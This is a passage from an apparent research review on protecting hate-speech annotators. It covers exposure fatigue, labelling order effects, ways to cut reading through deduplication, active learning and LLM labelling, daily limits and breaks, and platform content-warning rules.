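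Li, Swartz and colleagues, in *Reducing Traumatic Memory Intrusions by Timing Their Re-Encoding*, use a computational model of memory to argue that rest periods and spaced sessions may strengthen traumatic memories. ACT-R, a well-known memory model, shows how this could happen. Each time a person encounters something, they form a new memory trace, which then fades. In versions of the model that account for spacing, the new trace fades faster if the memory was still fresh when the trace formed. Ten viewings in an hour would therefore leave a strong memory that day, but months later it would be weaker than the memory left by ten viewings spread over several weeks.

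A follow-up paper, *Individualized Predictions of Forgetting and Intrusiveness of Traumatic Stimuli from Forgetting Rates* (Li, van Rijn and colleagues, 2026), develops a method for predicting how long people retain emotional memories, based on the intervals between viewings and characteristics of each person's memory. If such predictions work, the best schedule could differ between annotators.

How far any of this applies to labelling is uncertain. The spacing effect concerns repeated encounters with the same material, but an annotator usually sees each post once. Fifty racist posts on the same theme might act as repetitions of the same material, or as separate items that mostly fade from memory on their own. Long sessions also have drawbacks that a model of memory leaves out, such as exhaustion during the session. In 2025 Gauthier and colleagues were still calling for trials of changes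 to task pacing, so there is little basis for replacing short sessions with long ones.

### How labels change during a task

Exposure can affect labels well before it affects annotators' health. Early and late labels may also differ for several reasons. Practice makes annotators faster, and tiredness is likely to make them commit more mistakes of all kinds. Desensitised annotators, who react less strongly to hateful material than they once did, would mostly err by passing hateful posts as acceptable.

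*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) reports that the time people took to label a tweet dropped at the start of a session. The researchers estimated that this early phase lasted about 25 tweets. They compared it with the next 25 and discarded everything after the fiftieth tweet, partly because some workers showed possible signs of fatigue. When annotators speed up in the first few minutes, the change may therefore come from practice rather than carelessness. If a cap is as low as 25 tweets, annotators may do all of their work while still learning the task.

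The best experiment on the order of hate speech tasks is by Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*. They randomly assigned 917 American Prolific workers to five versions of a task in which each person labelled up to 50 tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Every version used the same 3,000 tweets, and three people in each version labelled each tweet.

| Version of the task | Labelled hate speech | Labelled offensive |
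|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

The last two rows are the most relevant to fatigue. Annotators labelled 59.0% of tweets offensive when they did that task first, and 54.4% when they had already labelled the tweets for hate speech. They labelled 33.5% of tweets as hate speech in the first pass and 31.8% in the second. They therefore gave fewer positive labels in the second pass, by 4.6 percentage points for offensiveness and 1.7 for hate speech.

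The smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance. Kern and colleagues report a *t* statistic of 5.93 for the 1.4-point difference in hate speech labels between the two-screen versions. With about 9,000 judgements in each version, a simple comparison gives a *t* of only about 2, and even that assumes all judgements are independent, which those by the same person are not. The 4.6-point fall in offensive labels is less likely to be due to chance.

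Kern and colleagues say fatigue might explain why their classifiers did worse when tested against offensive-language labels from the second pass than against those from the first. If tiredness had made all later work less reliable, one would expect a similar drop for hate speech labels, but they saw none.

Random guessing does not explain the results either. The shares of offensive and hate speech labels both fell, but annotators who guess say yes about half the time, which would have moved both shares towards 50%. That would have lowered the offensive share and raised the hate speech share. The annotators could have become desensitised, or they could have been tired and chosen "no" by default. The tweets may also have had less impact because the annotators had already read all of them.

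The order of questions can also change labels before fatigue has time to build up. Kern and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), in which annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it followed the question about offensive language. That drop is bigger than either of the drops between the two passes. The share labelled as offensive language instead rose, from 33.8% when that question came first to 35.4% when it came second. Without an explanation for such differences, it would be a mistake to attribute every late change to tiredness.

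The label or score an annotator gives one item can also affect what they give the next. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found clear evidence of this in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, which looked for correlations between successive labels in three crowdsourced datasets. An annotator who has just chosen a label may be either more or less likely to choose it again.

If all annotators see a batch of posts in the same order, a severe threat may make the mild insult after it look harmless to all of them, and a majority vote will not correct that. Giving each annotator a different random order spreads these effects across the dataset but does not remove them from any one person's labels.

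*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* notes that moderators report becoming desensitised, but such reports don't measure how many hateful posts a desensitised person would let through. Someone's judgement can also change for reasons other than exposure. One MTurk worker told Hettiachchi and colleagues that on some days the thought of "how sensitive the whole world is" might lead them to label a tweet as not hate speech. If mood varies that much from day to day, a requester who compares Monday's labels with Friday's could mistake a bad mood for the effect of a week's work.

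The experiments on labelling also cover much shorter periods than the health surveys. Hettiachchi and colleagues' annotators took about 15 seconds per tweet, so labelling 50 tweets takes about 12 minutes, and going through them twice takes about 25. Some annotators work longer, including the woman who needed a break from hate speech every half hour. To find out what happens in a second or third hour, a requester could randomly assign annotators to see the same posts early or late in the session and compare the labels. Including both clearly hateful and clearly harmless posts would help to separate fatigue from desensitisation, since tired annotators should make more mistakes on both kinds and desensitised ones mainly on the hateful posts.

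## Reducing the abusive material that people must read

The first way to protect annotators is to reduce the number of times people must read abusive posts. It is still uncertain whether the hours, frequency or severity of exposure does the most damage, but a post that nobody reads adds to none of them. Dividing the work among more people spreads the same exposure more widely, and blurring or rewording the material makes the exposure milder without removing it.

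A requester can estimate the total before posting any tasks:

abusive readings = items × judgements per item × abusive share

Suppose a requester has 12,000 posts, 40% of them abusive, and collects three judgements on each. Annotators would make 36,000 judgements, 14,400 of them on abusive posts. If 10% of the posts are duplicates, removing them leaves 10,800. The requester could then collect two judgements on each post, and a third only when the first two differ. If they differ on 25% of posts, annotators make 24,300 judgements (21,600 plus 2,700). If 40% of those are still on abusive posts, that is 9,720, about a third fewer than before.

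The share might rise, because people may disagree more often about abusive posts than harmless ones. But even if all 2,700 disputed posts were abusive, the total would be 11,340, still below 14,400.

The 25% figure is realistic. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) report 72% raw agreement between MTurk workers on whether a tweet was hateful, which would send about 28% of tweets to a third person. With yes-or-no labels, skipping the third judgement when the first two agree never changes the majority label.

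The requester loses some of the record of disagreement. When three annotators would split two to one, the dissenter has a one-in-three chance of coming third, and the requester then never collects their label. In the example, 4,050 posts would have split three annotators, and 1,350 of those would now look unanimous. This matters most for material such as reclaimed slurs, which members of the same group may judge differently. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) criticises simple aggregation of labels for failing to capture such differences.

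### Removing duplicates

Mu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication*, found identical posts in 18 of 20 social media datasets. They replaced usernames and links with placeholders, so the same message sent to two people counted as one. They then looked for near-duplicates by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one post into another.

Exact copies made up 8% of the largest of their five offensive-language datasets and less than 2% of the other four. Removing near-duplicates as well cut the datasets by 1% to 21%. The 10% in the example therefore usually depends on removing near-duplicates too.

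Removing copies also improves the data. Mu and colleagues found identical posts with different labels, and a post that appears in both the training and the test data can make a classifier look better than it is. The main risk is removing too much. Mu and colleagues set their threshold at 20 edits, so the program could treat two short insults as copies even when they name different ethnic groups. Someone should check a sample of the removed posts.

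### Active learning

In active learning, a model picks the items most worth labelling. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, simulated this with posts that already had labels, so nobody had to read anything new. They first trained a classifier on 20 posts chosen by keyword. They then added the labels of the 50 remaining posts with the least certain predictions, retrained the classifier, and repeated this until they had used 2,000 labels.

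In each of the six pools of 20,000 posts, at least one classifier needed only 170 labels to reach 90% of the score of the best model trained on the whole pool. Most of that saving came from stopping early rather than from how the posts were chosen. On Wikipedia comments with 5% or 10% personal attacks, choosing comments at random added only 100 to 150 labels to the number a pretrained classifier needed.

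Active learning may even increase the number of abusive posts that annotators read. In the Wikipedia pool with 5% attacks, the pretrained classifier needed 220 labels, including the 20 it started with. Random selection would have needed 300 to 350 beyond the first 20, and only about 15 to 18 of those would have been attacks. Annotators would read more attacks with active learning if attacks made up over 9% of the 200 posts the classifier chose, and Kirk, Vidgen and Hale found that its choices moved towards an even split between attacks and other posts. They measured the risk to annotators by the number of posts viewed, but they acknowledge that posts a model is uncertain about may also be more harmful to label.

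Rahman, Murthy and colleagues tested a version that picks the posts *most likely* to be hateful. In a simulation on their 4,725 labelled tweets, it found about 80% of the hateful ones after half the judgements. Total reading fell by half but hateful reading fell by only a fifth, so the hateful share of what annotators would read rose from 14% to about 23%.

Active learning helps less when another model has already filtered the posts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* used a language model to narrow 277,902 German TikTok comments to 25,974 about immigration. None of the four active learning methods it tested on these comments was reliably better than random selection.

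### Reusing existing datasets

Developers can also train a model on an existing dataset and then adapt it with fewer new labels, a form of transfer learning. In their guidance on harmful text, Kirk and colleagues recommend both this and active learning to limit annotators' exposure.

The new model may inherit the old dataset's gaps. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues point out that a dataset collected with a list of hateful words will miss any hate expressed without them. They also describe a well-known dataset in which one user wrote 96% of the racist tweets. A model trained on it could learn to recognise that user's habits rather than racism.

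Old datasets can also help to choose new posts. Rahman, Murthy and colleagues trained five kinds of model on five earlier datasets, then drew their sample from tweets that at least one model scored above a threshold. About 14% of the tweets they analysed were hateful, compared with less than 3% of tweets in general. A random sample would have needed more than 22,000 tweets to contain the same number of hateful ones, about 667. The method saved annotators from reading many tweets, but nearly all of those tweets were harmless.

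### Having a language model label everything

The TikTok study is the most useful recent comparison of human and model labels. Six Prolific annotators labelled 5,000 of the comments for hostility to immigrants, and GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974. The researchers trained the same classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against the majority judgement of human annotators. The scores below are macro-F1, which reflects both missed hostility and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

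| Training labels | Cost | Score, ModernGBERT classifier | Score, german-bert classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 human labels, chosen by active learning | $44 | 0.703 | 0.714 |
| 3,800 human labels | $316 | 0.726 | 0.740 |
| 3,800 GPT-5.2 labels | $4 | 0.760 | 0.736 |
| 24,774 GPT-5.2 labels | $28 | 0.771 | 0.718 |

Three of the four classifiers tested, all except german-bert, did better when trained on the large set of model labels than on the human labels. The model labels cost about a tenth as much, plus $6 for the initial filtering. The human training labels came from one annotator per comment. A majority vote of three annotators might have done better, but it would have tripled the cost and the exposure.

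GPT-5.2 was much less reliable on individual comments than these scores might suggest. The annotators agreed with only 61% of its hostile labels. Its results also depended on how the task was worded. It labelled 30.2% of the comments hostile when the researchers asked one overall question, but 21.8% when they asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants and whether it portrayed them negatively.

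If a model had labelled the training comments, people would still have had to read the comments reserved for testing and tuning the classifiers. Those comments accounted for 4,350 of the six annotators' 8,150 judgements, so replacing the other 3,800 with model labels would have cut the human reading by a little under half. A requester could also shrink the test set, but would then know less about how well the classifier works.

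*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) measures accuracy more directly. Labels from the smaller model GPT-5-mini matched existing human labels on 86.4% of texts generated by language models, and new human labels on 87.6% of a further 900. In the first set, the model labelled 748 harmless texts as hateful and 270 hateful texts as harmless. A moderation system trained on such labels could learn to remove too many harmless texts.

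### Model bias

A majority vote can correct some human mistakes, but a single model tends to make the same mistake on every similar post, and collecting more labels from it will not help. In the TikTok study, the share of comments about border control labelled hostile was 49 percentage points higher for GPT-5.2 than for the annotators. The other model tested had the same problem. Because few comments were on this topic, the errors barely affected the overall scores, and a requester who checked only those scores would have missed them.

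Hasan, Hasan and Sarkar (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?*, tested 17 models on 5,000 Bangla comments. They told each model to act as an annotator with a particular identity, such as male or female, and checked whether its label for the same comment changed. They found bias and unstable labels, and larger models were not consistently better. GPT-4o Mini had an F1 score of only 42.4% when told to act as a politician. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, so these scores are a poor guide to current models, but they are still a good reason to check a model in the project's language before relying on it.

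### Having a model label the easy part

A requester can also have a model label everything and ask people to relabel only the items on which the model is least confident. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues in which this cut costs by 50% to 96%.

However, a model's confidence can be a poor predictor of its mistakes. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) compared several ways of finding a small model's errors in 898 conversations between software developers. Checking the conversations with low confidence scores caught 14% of the errors, and checking those where another language model disagreed with the first caught 5%. The best method, which caught 69%, used a separate program trained on human labels to look for conversations with confusing signals, such as harsh criticism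 followed by agreement.

They then applied this method to 124,757 new conversations. The program flagged 1,874 (1.5%), which two of the researchers reviewed in about 16 hours. They changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic.

Rahman, Imran and Damevski estimate that the final labels are 99.90% accurate, but toxicity was so rare that labelling every conversation non-toxic would also have been over 99% accurate. Their check of 5,000 unflagged conversations implies that about 100 toxic ones remained unidentified, compared with 946 labelled toxic. The check required reading more than twice as many conversations as the method itself, but nearly all of them were harmless, so it added little exposure to abuse.

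The reviewers could see the model's label and explanation when they decided. *Double Triangle Annotation* cites research by Schroeder and colleagues in which annotators who saw a model's labels tended to defer to them and worked no faster. Hiding the model's suggestion should therefore make reviewers more independent without slowing them down.

### Whether people are left with worse material

There is good evidence that these methods can increase the proportion of abusive material in what people read. In the GitHub study, at least 8.3% of the flagged conversations were toxic, compared with 0.76% of the whole collection.

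Harder cases are not necessarily more severe, though. The program that flagged conversations relied mainly on signs of rising tension and subtle criticism. It gave little weight to open hostility, probably because the language model already detected it. People who check a model's uncertain cases may therefore see more ambiguous material and less of the most severe abuse. They will see more severe abuse if they are instead sent the cases the model rates as most dangerous.

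The evidence from employed moderators is mixed. In The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025), TikTok says its moderators removed 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos as automated systems took on more of them, and now concentrate on cases that depend on context. TikTok is describing its own system, and the figure counts videos removed, not videos watched. Of the 13 moderators interviewed, 12 said their AI tools made the job harder. Their examples were mostly about correcting bad suggestions and handling appeals, so they are better evidence of extra work than of extra distress.

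None of these studies measured whether a denser or more difficult stream harms annotators, though Kirk and colleagues argue that density increases the risk. Until someone tests this, requesters should at least recalculate the abusive share after automating part of the work. Suppose a model labelled 6,000 of the 10,800 posts in the invented example, and 70% of the remaining 4,800 were abusive. If a quarter of those posts needed a third judgement, annotators would read abusive posts 7,560 times. If the harder posts divided annotators more often and half needed one, the total would be 8,400. Both totals are lower than the 9,720 without the model, but 70% of the posts that annotators opened would be abusive, instead of 40%.

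## Setting batch sizes, session lengths and daily limits

People still have to label the posts that remain after filtering and automation. The requester must decide how many go in a batch, how long annotators work before a break, and how much one person may do in a day. Several projects have published their limits, but none of those described below tested its limit against a different one.

Three of the projects used students. For *STEMTOX* (Swain, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), master's and doctoral students sorted 6,300 memes into toxic and normal, then sorted the toxic ones into hateful, dangerous and offensive. For *BanglaMemeX* (Sakib, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), three paid linguistics undergraduates labeled 3,000 Bangla memes and explained the metaphors in each. For *Short is the Road that Leads from Fear to Hate* (Saha, Garimella and colleagues, 2021), seven undergraduates looked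 through Indian WhatsApp messages for "fear speech", which tries to make readers afraid of a religious or ethnic group.

In *Explainable Abuse Detection as Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, Calabrese, Ross and Lapata (2022) asked MTurk workers to mark the words that made a post break a hate speech policy. In *EMOBENCH-UA*, Dementieva, Babakov and Fraser (2025) filtered out the most toxic Ukrainian tweets before asking crowd workers on Toloka to label emotions in the rest.

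*NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (Bonaldi, Chung and colleagues, 2024), a guide to research on replies that challenge hate speech, recommends at most three hours of annotation a day. In March 2018, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, announced that moderators would view disturbing content for no more than four hours a day.

| Source | Limit | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Swain and colleagues | 50 memes a day | Annotators' mental safety |
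| Sakib and colleagues | 40 to 50 memes a day | Fatigue and label quality |
| Sakib and colleagues | 10 to 15 minutes' break after every 45 to 50 minutes, in sessions of 6 to 7 hours | Fatigue, label quality and wellbeing |
| Saha and colleagues | Batches of 100 posts, later 500 | Batches grew as annotators became more skilled |
| Calabrese and colleagues | Batches of 30 posts, with a quiz after each | Small batches for welfare, quizzes for consistency |
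| Dementieva and colleagues | 30 minutes' break after 25 pages | Fatigue |
| Bonaldi and colleagues | 3 hours a day | Mental health |
| YouTube | 4 hours a day of disturbing content | Moderators' wellbeing |

Both daily limits on items come from teams whose supervisors knew every annotator. The two crowd projects describe batch sizes and breaks but no daily limit.

### Where the numbers come from

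Swain and colleagues call their limit an extra safety measure but don't explain why they chose 50. Sakib and colleagues based theirs on a trial round, in which their annotators reported that beyond 40 to 50 memes they became less attentive and found it harder to tell degrees of sarcasm and offensiveness apart. This is a reasonable way to choose a limit for label quality, but it relies on self-reports from three people. The trial round also contained only 50 memes, so it could reveal little about what happens after 50.

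This limit probably had little effect. Annotators took about ten minutes per meme on average. A session of six to seven hours, less the required breaks, leaves between 4.5 and 5.8 hours for labelling, enough for 27 to 35 memes. If these figures are right, the session usually ended before anyone reached the limit.

Saha and colleagues increased their batch size fivefold because the annotators had learned the task. That makes sense for accuracy, but it doesn't mean practised annotators can safely read more, since practice may make them faster without making the messages less upsetting.

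Bonaldi and colleagues write that simple precautions are "enough to safeguard the annotators' mental health", and credit them to a 2019 paper on detecting abusive content. The precautions are the three-hour limit, regular breaks, several meetings, and an explanation of how the research benefits society. The text of the 2019 paper warns that viewing abuse can harm researchers and refers readers to a checklist in an online appendix, but it does not mention three hours or report a test of any limit.

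Bonaldi and colleagues don't cite a test either, so "enough" is much too strong. It would need evidence that annotators who followed the precautions stayed as well as similar people who labelled harmless text. The nearest evidence is Gauthier and colleagues' survey of international moderators, who averaged about three hours a day on distressing material. About a quarter of them had probable PTSD. Much of the material was far worse than hateful text, and the work may not have caused their illness, but the survey is no evidence that three hours a day is safe, whatever the material.

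YouTube's four-hour daily limit has the same problem. Gauthier and colleagues' estimates of the effect of an extra hour are too imprecise to distinguish between limits of three, four, and four and a half hours. The main argument for four hours may be that it is half an ordinary working day.

A requester still has to pick a number, and a cautious guess is better than no limit. But neither 50 items nor three hours has been tested as a safe limit for annotators.

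### What each unit leaves out

A limit on the number of items does not limit how long annotators work. Fifty memes take 25 minutes at 30 seconds each, but would take more than eight hours at the ten minutes per meme that Sakib and colleagues report. So the two daily limits on memes could allow very different amounts of work, even though the numbers are almost identical. Sakib and colleagues' sessions fit 4.5 to 5.8 hours of labelling, which is still well over the three hours that Bonaldi and colleagues recommend.

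Length causes the same problem with text. The messages in Saha and colleagues' labelled dataset, including near-duplicates, averaged more than 460 words. At 250 words a minute, a batch of 500 such messages would take over 15 hours to read, while 500 tweets of 25 words each would take 50 minutes.

A time limit does not account for how many posts an annotator reads. In three hours, an annotator who spends 20 seconds on each post can read 540, and one who spends ten seconds can read 1,080. If 40% of the posts are abusive, the first reads 216 abusive posts and the second reads 432.

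Neither unit reflects how much of the material is abusive. In Swain and colleagues' first stage, 77% of the memes were toxic, so a day's 50 memes contained 38 or 39 toxic ones on average. In the second stage, annotators saw only memes that had been labelled toxic in the first. The limit stayed at 50, but the number of toxic memes a day rose by about 30%. In Sakib and colleagues' dataset, about 35% of memes were at least slightly offensive, and 11% were very offensive or hateful. A day of 45 memes would contain about 16 that were at least slightly offensive, including about five that were very offensive or hateful.

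A requester could limit the number of abusive items directly, but nobody knows for certain which items are abusive until someone has labelled them. The requester could count the annotator's own labels and end the session after, say, 40 abusive posts, but this gives an annotator who is paid by the item and wants to keep working a reason to mark abusive posts as harmless. Counting the posts that a classifier predicts to be abusive avoids this incentive, although the classifier's errors will make the count inaccurate.

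Accounting for severity is even harder. A requester could give each item points, such as one for an insult and five for a graphic threat, and limit the total. The points would be arbitrary, because no study has measured how many insults do as much harm as one video of a killing. A separate, lower limit for the worst category is simpler, and at least prevents an annotator from filling a whole day's limit with it.

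No single unit fully measures exposure, so a sensible rule combines two. An annotator might stop after 100 posts or 45 minutes, whichever comes first. The time limit applies when posts are unusually long, and the post limit applies when the annotator works unusually fast.

Limits on labelling can also leave out other work on the same material, such as screening. Before Sakib and colleagues' main annotation began, native speakers manually screened images and removed nearly 19,000 memes whose meaning was purely literal. Someone who screens images in the morning and labels memes in the afternoon has more exposure than the labelling limit accounts for.

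### Why a small batch is not a daily limit

Calabrese and colleagues gave each annotator 30 posts at a time and invited them to take a break afterwards. Small batches give people frequent chances to submit their work and leave. But they don't limit how much a person reads, because an annotator who finishes one batch can start another.

Calabrese and colleagues ran separate tasks for hateful and non-hateful posts, and admitted people to the non-hateful task only after they had completed at least 300 annotations, or ten batches, in the hateful one. This gave annotators a reason to keep working on hateful posts. The requirement probably improved quality, since annotators had plenty of practice before they started the non-hateful task, but it also meant that nobody could do only the milder task.

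Similarly, a daily limit doesn't cap the total over a project. Swain and colleagues divided the first stage evenly among 12 annotators, with three judgements on each meme, which came to 1,575 judgements per person, or 32 days at 50 a day. The second stage added about 1,214 each, or another 25 days. Over those 57 days, the average annotator viewed toxic memes about 2,430 times. A requester worried about accumulated exposure also needs a project limit, such as 500 abusive items per person, though there is no good evidence for choosing that number either.

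### Enforcing a limit on a crowd platform

Swain and colleagues enforced their daily limit by giving out only that day's memes, in an updated document and spreadsheet. This works well because annotators cannot work ahead. It is easy with 12 known students, but takes more effort with hundreds of people who choose their own tasks.

If a requester posts a day's batches where any qualified worker can take them, the fastest workers may take several each, so the requester has to count batches per worker. Platforms already provide some tools for this. Dementieva and colleagues used automated rules on Toloka to suspend workers who answered too quickly or skipped three pages in a row, with a one-day ban for skipping. A similar rule could suspend workers for the rest of the day once they reach their daily limit, as long as the requester makes clear that this is not a punishment.

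On MTurk, Calabrese and colleagues admitted workers to each task by granting them a qualification. A requester could withdraw the qualification when a worker reaches the daily limit and restore it the next day. The project could also host the task on its own website, which can check each worker's identifier and stop loading posts once they reach the limit.

If a daily limit resets at midnight, someone can label 100 posts at 11 p.m. and another 100 an hour later. Counting the previous 24 hours prevents this and avoids arguments about time zones. If the limit applies separately to each task, people may get around it by switching tasks. Dementieva and colleagues, for example, split their labelling into two projects with different emotions. A requester who splits abusive posts this way should add up the work across all parts.

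None of these methods covers work for other requesters, so an annotator who reaches the limit on one hate speech project can immediately start another elsewhere. Asking annotators to avoid similar work that day may help, but a requester cannot check whether they do, and an annotator who needs the money has little reason to comply. Only the platform could enforce a limit across requesters, by having requesters tag abusive tasks and then counting each worker's total.

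### When to schedule breaks

Sakib and colleagues required a break of 10 to 15 minutes after every 45 to 50 minutes of work. Their labelling tool showed a reminder after 45 minutes, and the supervising researchers enforced the break. On days when annotators reported an unusual amount of very offensive material, they received an extra break of 20 to 30 minutes. Saha and colleagues only advised their annotators to take regular breaks and not to finish the work in one sitting.

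Dementieva and colleagues scheduled a 30-minute break after 25 pages instead of after a set time. They allowed for a pace of at least 20 pages an hour, at which 25 pages take no more than 75 minutes. To prevent rushing, they banned annotators who spent less than 15 seconds on each of three consecutive pages. An annotator who spent just over 15 seconds a page could therefore reach the break in little more than six minutes, while one who took five minutes a page would work for just over two hours first.

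For abusive content, breaks after a set time make more sense for slow, detailed work, and breaks after a set number of items make more sense for quick judgements. Nobody has compared the two. There is also no good evidence that 45 minutes is the right interval, and it would have been too long for the MTurk worker who needed a break from hate speech every half hour.

Annotators can easily ignore a reminder to pause if no supervisor is present. The website can enforce the pause by not showing the next item until the time is up. The pause is best placed between batches. Many platforms limit the time workers have to submit a task, and a pause in the middle could use up that time. It could also leave a disturbing post on the screen while the annotator waits.

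A forced break can fail if it is unpaid, because annotators may spend it on another requester's task. Sakib and colleagues told their annotators to stop looking at the memes altogether during breaks, which is easier to ask of people who are not doing other paid work at the time.

A low daily limit can make long breaks unnecessary. One hundred posts at 20 seconds each take 33 minutes, so a rule that requires a break after 45 minutes would never apply. A more useful rule would divide the posts into five batches of 20, each taking a little under seven minutes, and let annotators stop for as long as they like after any batch.

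### What goes into a batch

Two batches of the same size can be very different to read. Each of Calabrese and colleagues' batches contained posts associated with a single policy rule, so an annotator could receive 30 posts that threatened people, or 30 that compared people to animals or vermin. Keeping to one rule makes the labels more consistent because annotators have to remember only one set of instructions, but it also means they see no milder posts in between. Projects that use the same instructions for every post don't have this reason to sort posts by type.

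Labelling in stages also concentrates abusive material. Swain and colleagues chose two stages to reduce errors. The first required 18,900 judgements and the second 14,562, and about 29,100 of the 33,462 total were on toxic memes. If annotators had chosen among all four final categories at once, they would have made 18,900 judgements, about 14,600 of them on toxic memes, so the two-stage design doubled the number of times people viewed toxic memes. Agreement was high in both stages, but without a one-stage comparison we cannot tell whether the gain in accuracy justified the extra exposure.

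Random assignment is a good start for making batches similar. If 40% of the posts in a pool are abusive and each annotator gets 100 chosen at random, about 95% of batches will contain between 30 and 50 abusive posts. The variation could be much greater if the requester hands out posts in the order they were collected, because a single hostile thread could fill a batch.

A requester who has already run a classifier on the posts can spread abusive content across batches more evenly than random assignment would. Suppose there are 10,800 posts and each batch holds 20. The requester sorts the posts by the classifier's abuse score and cuts the sorted list into 20 bands of 540 posts. Each batch receives one post from each band, in random order. Every batch then covers a similar range of abuse, to the extent that the classifier's scores are accurate.

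Requesters can also add harmless posts, which lowers the proportion of abusive posts but not their number. In the invented example from the previous section, annotators make 24,300 judgements, of which 9,720 (40%) are on abusive posts. To reduce the share to 20%, the requester would have to add 24,300 judgements on harmless posts, doubling the work. With the same annotators and the same daily limit on posts, each person would read half as many abusive posts a day for twice as many days. Each person would read fewer abusive posts in total only if the requester also recruited more annotators.

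Spending that much on harmless filler posts is hard to justify when no study has shown that a lower share of abusive posts is better for annotators. It makes more sense if the project needs labels on harmless posts anyway, in which case the requester should mix them in from the start rather than run a separate task.

The third judgements in the example need particular care because posts that divide the first two annotators may be more abusive than average. If the requester saves all 2,700 for the end, annotators could spend the last day reading only disputed posts. In the worst case, all of these would be abusive, and an annotator with a daily limit of 100 posts could read 100 abusive ones that day, compared with about 40 on earlier days. If the requester instead sends each disputed post to a third annotator as soon as the first two disagree, 27 annotators would each receive only about 12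 or 13 a day over eight days.

### What a limit costs in people, days and pay

A requester can work out the number of annotators before choosing a limit:

people needed = total judgements ÷ (daily limit × working days)

At 20 seconds each, the example's 24,300 judgements take 135 hours. With a limit of 100 judgements a day, each annotator works for 33 minutes a day and the project needs 243 person-days, where a person-day is one annotator's daily limit. Twenty-seven people could finish in nine days. Each would make 900 judgements, 360 of them on abusive posts. At $15 an hour, each would earn $8.33 a day, or $75 for the whole project.

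Other limits give very different results:

| Daily limit per person | Time a day | Abusive posts a day | Person-days needed | Pay a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 judgements | 17 minutes | 20 | 486 | $4.17 |
| 100 judgements | 33 minutes | 40 | 243 | $8.33 |
| 3 hours | 3 hours | 216 | 45 | $45 |
| None, with 8-hour shifts | 8 hours | 576 | about 17 | $120 |

Labelling wages are $2,025 in every row because the limit changes who does the work and when, but not the amount of work. The requester's extra cost is for recruitment and training. If each person needs half an hour of paid training, 27 people cost $202.50 to train. The smallest possible team is three, since some posts need three different annotators. Training them would cost $22.50, but each would read about 3,240 abusive posts.

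Having 27 people each read 360 abusive posts, rather than three people each read 3,240, prevents a few people from bearing nearly all of the risk. Whether it also reduces total harm depends on how harm rises with exposure, which is uncertain. However, a larger group is more likely to include someone who is especially vulnerable.

Each person could also complete the same 900 judgements in three days of 300, which would mean 100 minutes of work and about 120 abusive posts a day. The surveys that link daily exposure to worse symptoms give some reason to consider fewer, heavier days, although they covered people who did this work for months. If the deadline allows, nine days of 100 judgements with rest days in between would avoid both long sessions and daily exposure.

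The calculation assumes that everyone does their full share every day, which is unlikely on a crowd platform. If annotators work an average of six days out of nine, 27 people will make only 16,200 judgements in that time. The requester would need 41 people to finish on schedule, or about two weeks with the same 27.

Requesters without spare capacity will face pressure to relax the limit as the deadline approaches. This may have happened at YouTube, where a former moderator who sued the company in 2020 alleged that it was chronically understaffed and that moderators regularly exceeded the four-hour limit. A requester who has planned for absences can extend the project or recruit more people instead of asking the remaining annotators to do more.

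A low limit also reduces what annotators can earn. Sakib and colleagues did not penalise annotators who did less on difficult days, but they paid 5 taka per meme, so anyone who did less still earned less. The annotator in the example earns only $8.33 a day. Someone who depends on crowd work will look for other tasks once the 33 minutes are up, and some of those may also contain abusive content. Unless the requester makes up some of the lost income, a strict limit may reduce a person's exposure from this project more than it reduces their total exposure.

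## Warning annotators, obtaining consent and letting them stop

A requester can't limit what an annotator reads for other requesters, so annotators need to know what a task contains before they accept it. Warnings and consent forms are supposed to tell them, although experiments suggest that warnings mostly don't protect people from the effects of the content itself.

### What the platforms require

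Many of the projects described so far used MTurk, which no longer has rules for new tasks. It closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026).

The last version of Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Acceptable Use Policy* required requesters whose tasks might contain adult content to include in the title a fixed warning ending "Worker discretion is advised". They also had to restrict both the task and its preview to workers with the Adult Content Qualification, who had agreed to tasks that might contain such content.

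The policy's only example of adult content was nudity, so a requester with thousands of racist tweets could reasonably have concluded that they didn't need a warning. The fixed wording was also too general for a worker to know what kind of material to expect.

Prolific's rules are stricter, and they clearly cover hate speech because they count derogatory words as disturbing content. According to Prolific's *How do I run a study with sensitive or disturbing content?*, the requester chooses one of two labels, "Sensitive topics" or "Exposure to explicit or disturbing content", and adds keywords that name the material. "Graphic injuries" is an acceptable keyword, but "emotional video clips" is too vague. The study description repeats the warning in broader terms, and the consent form gives the most detail.

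Requesters should also turn on the Harmful Content filter, which shows the study only to people who have said they are willing to see harmful, graphic or upsetting content. The filter question doesn't mention sex, so Prolific tells requesters not to rely on it alone for sexually explicit material. Requesters may hide a study's purpose until the end, but not the type of content. If Prolific finds sensitive content without a warning, it may pause the study and put the requester's account on hold.

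For studies that use generative AI, Prolific also requires requesters to label tasks by type and severity, for example as mild, moderate or extreme, and to let participants skip any task without penalty. It states this right to skip only for generative AI studies, so annotators have a clearer right to skip a chatbot's insults than the same insults in tweets.

### What requesters tell annotators

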